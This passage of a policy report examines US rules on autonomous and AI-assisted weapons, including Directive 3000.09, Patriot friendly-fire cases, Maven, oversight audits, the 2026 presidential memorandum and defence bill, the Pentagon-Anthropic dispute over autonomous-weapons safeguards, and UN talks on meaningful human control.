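| Limits on each attack | Time | Time and area |
| Automatic defences exempt from senior review | Those of crewed bases and platforms | Also those of uncrewed vehicles, and defences linked by a network |
| Uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
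| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | Does not mention this exception |
| Software that is not a weapon | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |
| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles |

The missing rule on lost links probably makes little difference in practice, even though jamming is the main reason for giving drones more autonomy. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any with a mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to start searching when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior review, as it would have in 2012.

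The change to the waiver may also matter less than it seems, because another paragraph of the 2023 text, which the waiver does not cover, requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies such a weapon.

### Patriot, a target list and a searching drone

The directive constrains the three main kinds of system in very different ways.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review | What a person must do under the directive |
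|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Yes | Exempt | Supervise, with the ability to stop an engagement |
| Software that proposes targets | No | None | Nothing |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Yes | Twice | Decide when and where to use it |

Patriot entered service 28 years before the first version of the directive, so its original design never went through these reviews. A new system with the same modes would count as autonomous, because the directive classes a weapon by its most autonomous mode. It would probably be exempt when defending an air base against ballistic missiles. The exemption refers to "static defense of installations", so it fits less well when a battery protects troops in the field, as Echo did near Karbala.

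The directive's requirements on controls and training are more relevant to the 2003 shootdowns than its requirement for senior review. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. Controls that clearly showed what the system would do next might have warned the tactical director of this. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, so they formally exercised human judgement. But the directive also requires the services to make sure operators understand a weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, and the Army had not told that crew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles.

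Maven is outside the directive because it is not a weapon. People had chosen the target of the Tomahawks that hit the school at Minab, so those missiles would count as semi-autonomous and exempt. The directive does not cover outdated labels in a targeting database. The law of war does apply, and the UN mission relied on it in finding that the United States had failed to verify the target.

Even the drone that searches for its own targets, which is subject to the strictest procedure, needs no approval for individual attacks once officials have cleared it for a certain use. A drone that an operator locks on to a target before the link fails needs no senior review.

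### How well the Pentagon follows the rules

In October 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, published a rare report on military AI projects. It questioned officials from ten of more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest.

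The director of the GAO review described the tenets as a memo, not a binding instruction. They carry more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the department's plan for implementing them. That plan is well behind schedule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026, and that the office responsible had filled only three of its ten posts.

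The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office evaluates whether weapons under its oversight have met the directive's test standards.

Defences against drones will often fall within the exemption for bases and platforms, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main check on them. On 28 September Hegseth ordered the department to speed up those reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a familiar gun. The rule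 on repeated reviews will be safe only if officials treat a move from a remote desert base to one beside a city as a material change.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a joint targeting doctrine with a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

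The passages Bloomberg quotes do not define initiating an action, which could mean sending a drone for a closer look, putting a building on a target list, or firing. Only firing would make the system an autonomous weapon, which would need approval under Directive 3000.09 unless exempt. The doctrine therefore shows what planners expect but does not authorise anyone to field such a weapon.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. It also holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use.

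When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode, unless their computers do not count as AI or firing at an incoming missile does not count as a critical decision. The statement may be accurate about how the military uses Maven, but it is wrong as a general description of American weapons, and Directive 3000.09 would not require the Pentagon to follow it.

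### The presidential memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year.

The memorandum does not specify what the new text should contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". A person on the loop would satisfy this definition. If monitoring outcomes alone is enough, a person who sees the result of one attack and changes the settings before the next might also satisfy it. A revision based on this definition would be consistent with the existing directive, which already permits supervised and unsupervised autonomous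 weapons, but it would not support those who want a person to approve each strike.

A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He argued that one such incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the group then developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

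The Pentagon had published no revised directive by early December. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the rule. An unpublished new version could exist, since the Pentagon did not disclose the April doctrine for two months and has still not released it. That seems less likely because the 2012 and 2023 directives were both public, and developers and contractors need to know which rules to follow.

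In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. A modest update could address one obvious gap by applying some of the testing and training requirements for weapons to software that proposes targets.

### The defence bill

Congress could write parts of the policy into law, and the Pentagon could not then change those parts by itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, but also adds safeguards. The Arms Control Association reports that it draws largely on a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

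The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and must receive enough data to monitor it. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records could have helped explain the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 and shown whether AI helped choose targets in Iraq in 2024.

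The committee would also create a central collection of data on failures and near misses. With such a collection in 2003, the Patriot units in Kuwait might have learned of the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen, if someone had passed the reports on.

The draft would write the directive's review process into law and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, a use that a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which covers design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons.

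None of this binds the Pentagon unless both houses pass it and the president signs it. In October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that another part of the committee's draft, on a command for robotic systems, appeared only in the Senate's version and might be left out of the final one.

### Limits set by AI suppliers

Companies that supply commercial AI have some influence over where a human must decide. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, whose model Claude was used on Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

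On 27 February Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic's reasons were that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The government gave its reasoning in the June memorandum, which requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A unit that has planned an operation around a model would be in danger if the supplier objected halfway through.

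Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review. The limit would not have prevented the known use of Claude on Maven, where people approve the strikes, so the disagreement was mostly about who should decide on future weapons. If the Pentagon had accepted the limit, a supplier could have vetoed a weapon that senior officials had cleared. Under "any lawful use", Anthropic would have had to rely on a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite.

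The government has a good argument that a company should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But that is not a reason to refuse to agree in advance on uses that a product is unfit for. Manufacturers routinely state the conditions in which their equipment is safe, and the directive itself requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing.

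The June memorandum extended the policy to all suppliers. It orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a pattern of conduct.

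One company's refusal does not keep AI out of weapons if its competitors agree to supply it. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including Google, Oracle and OpenAI, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Pentagon had also not broken completely with Anthropic, which Bloomberg still described in June as a supplier to those networks.

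### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of experts has been drafting recommendations for a Review Conference scheduled for November 2026. States were still sharply divided when the group's first session of 2026 ended on 6 March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a new treaty there.

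The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2021 recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The proposal would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on where, for how long and in what situations armed forces may use them. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. The proposal would probably allow Phalanx at sea. It would ban a sentry gun that fired on people by itself, and would allow a drone searching for trucks only where there were few or no civilians.

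Supporters of a treaty include UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". The United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war is enough. It already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires attackers to take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The UN mission's findings on Minab partly support this view, because the mission needed no special rule on AI to conclude that the strike was unlawful. But it reached that conclusion after the strike had killed children, and a rule on how people must test and supervise a weapon could prevent some attacks that existing law can only condemn afterwards.

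A rule that a human must decide would be difficult to enforce because an observer cannot tell whether an operator is guiding a drone or the drone is choosing its own target, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. A ban on weapons with no manual mode would be easier to check, but many drones have both manual and autonomous modes, and a software update can add a new mode.

The most common demand is for "meaningful human control". The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated it in a joint statement in September 2025. The phrase has no agreed legal definition. It generally implies more than the American term "human judgment", because a commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, whereas control suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does. How much more it implies is disputed, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots disagrees with Bode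 and Watts even about Phalanx. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, reported by Military Times, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, since the person pressing it may lack the information or time to challenge the machine.

According to The Cove, Britain's military rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to "meaningful human control". In a single line, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions that the Financial Times had learned Britain might let AI choose targets in war. That mention is too brief to establish a change of policy. "Choose" could mean that software would propose targets for an officer to approve, which the existing British wording may already allow.

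A treaty on these lines would do little directly to prevent friendly fire. The law of war protects civilians and enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded, but its rules on choosing targets do not cover a force's own pilots. Limits on where and when weapons may fire automatically could still protect those pilots if the people who set the limits know where friendly aircraft will be.
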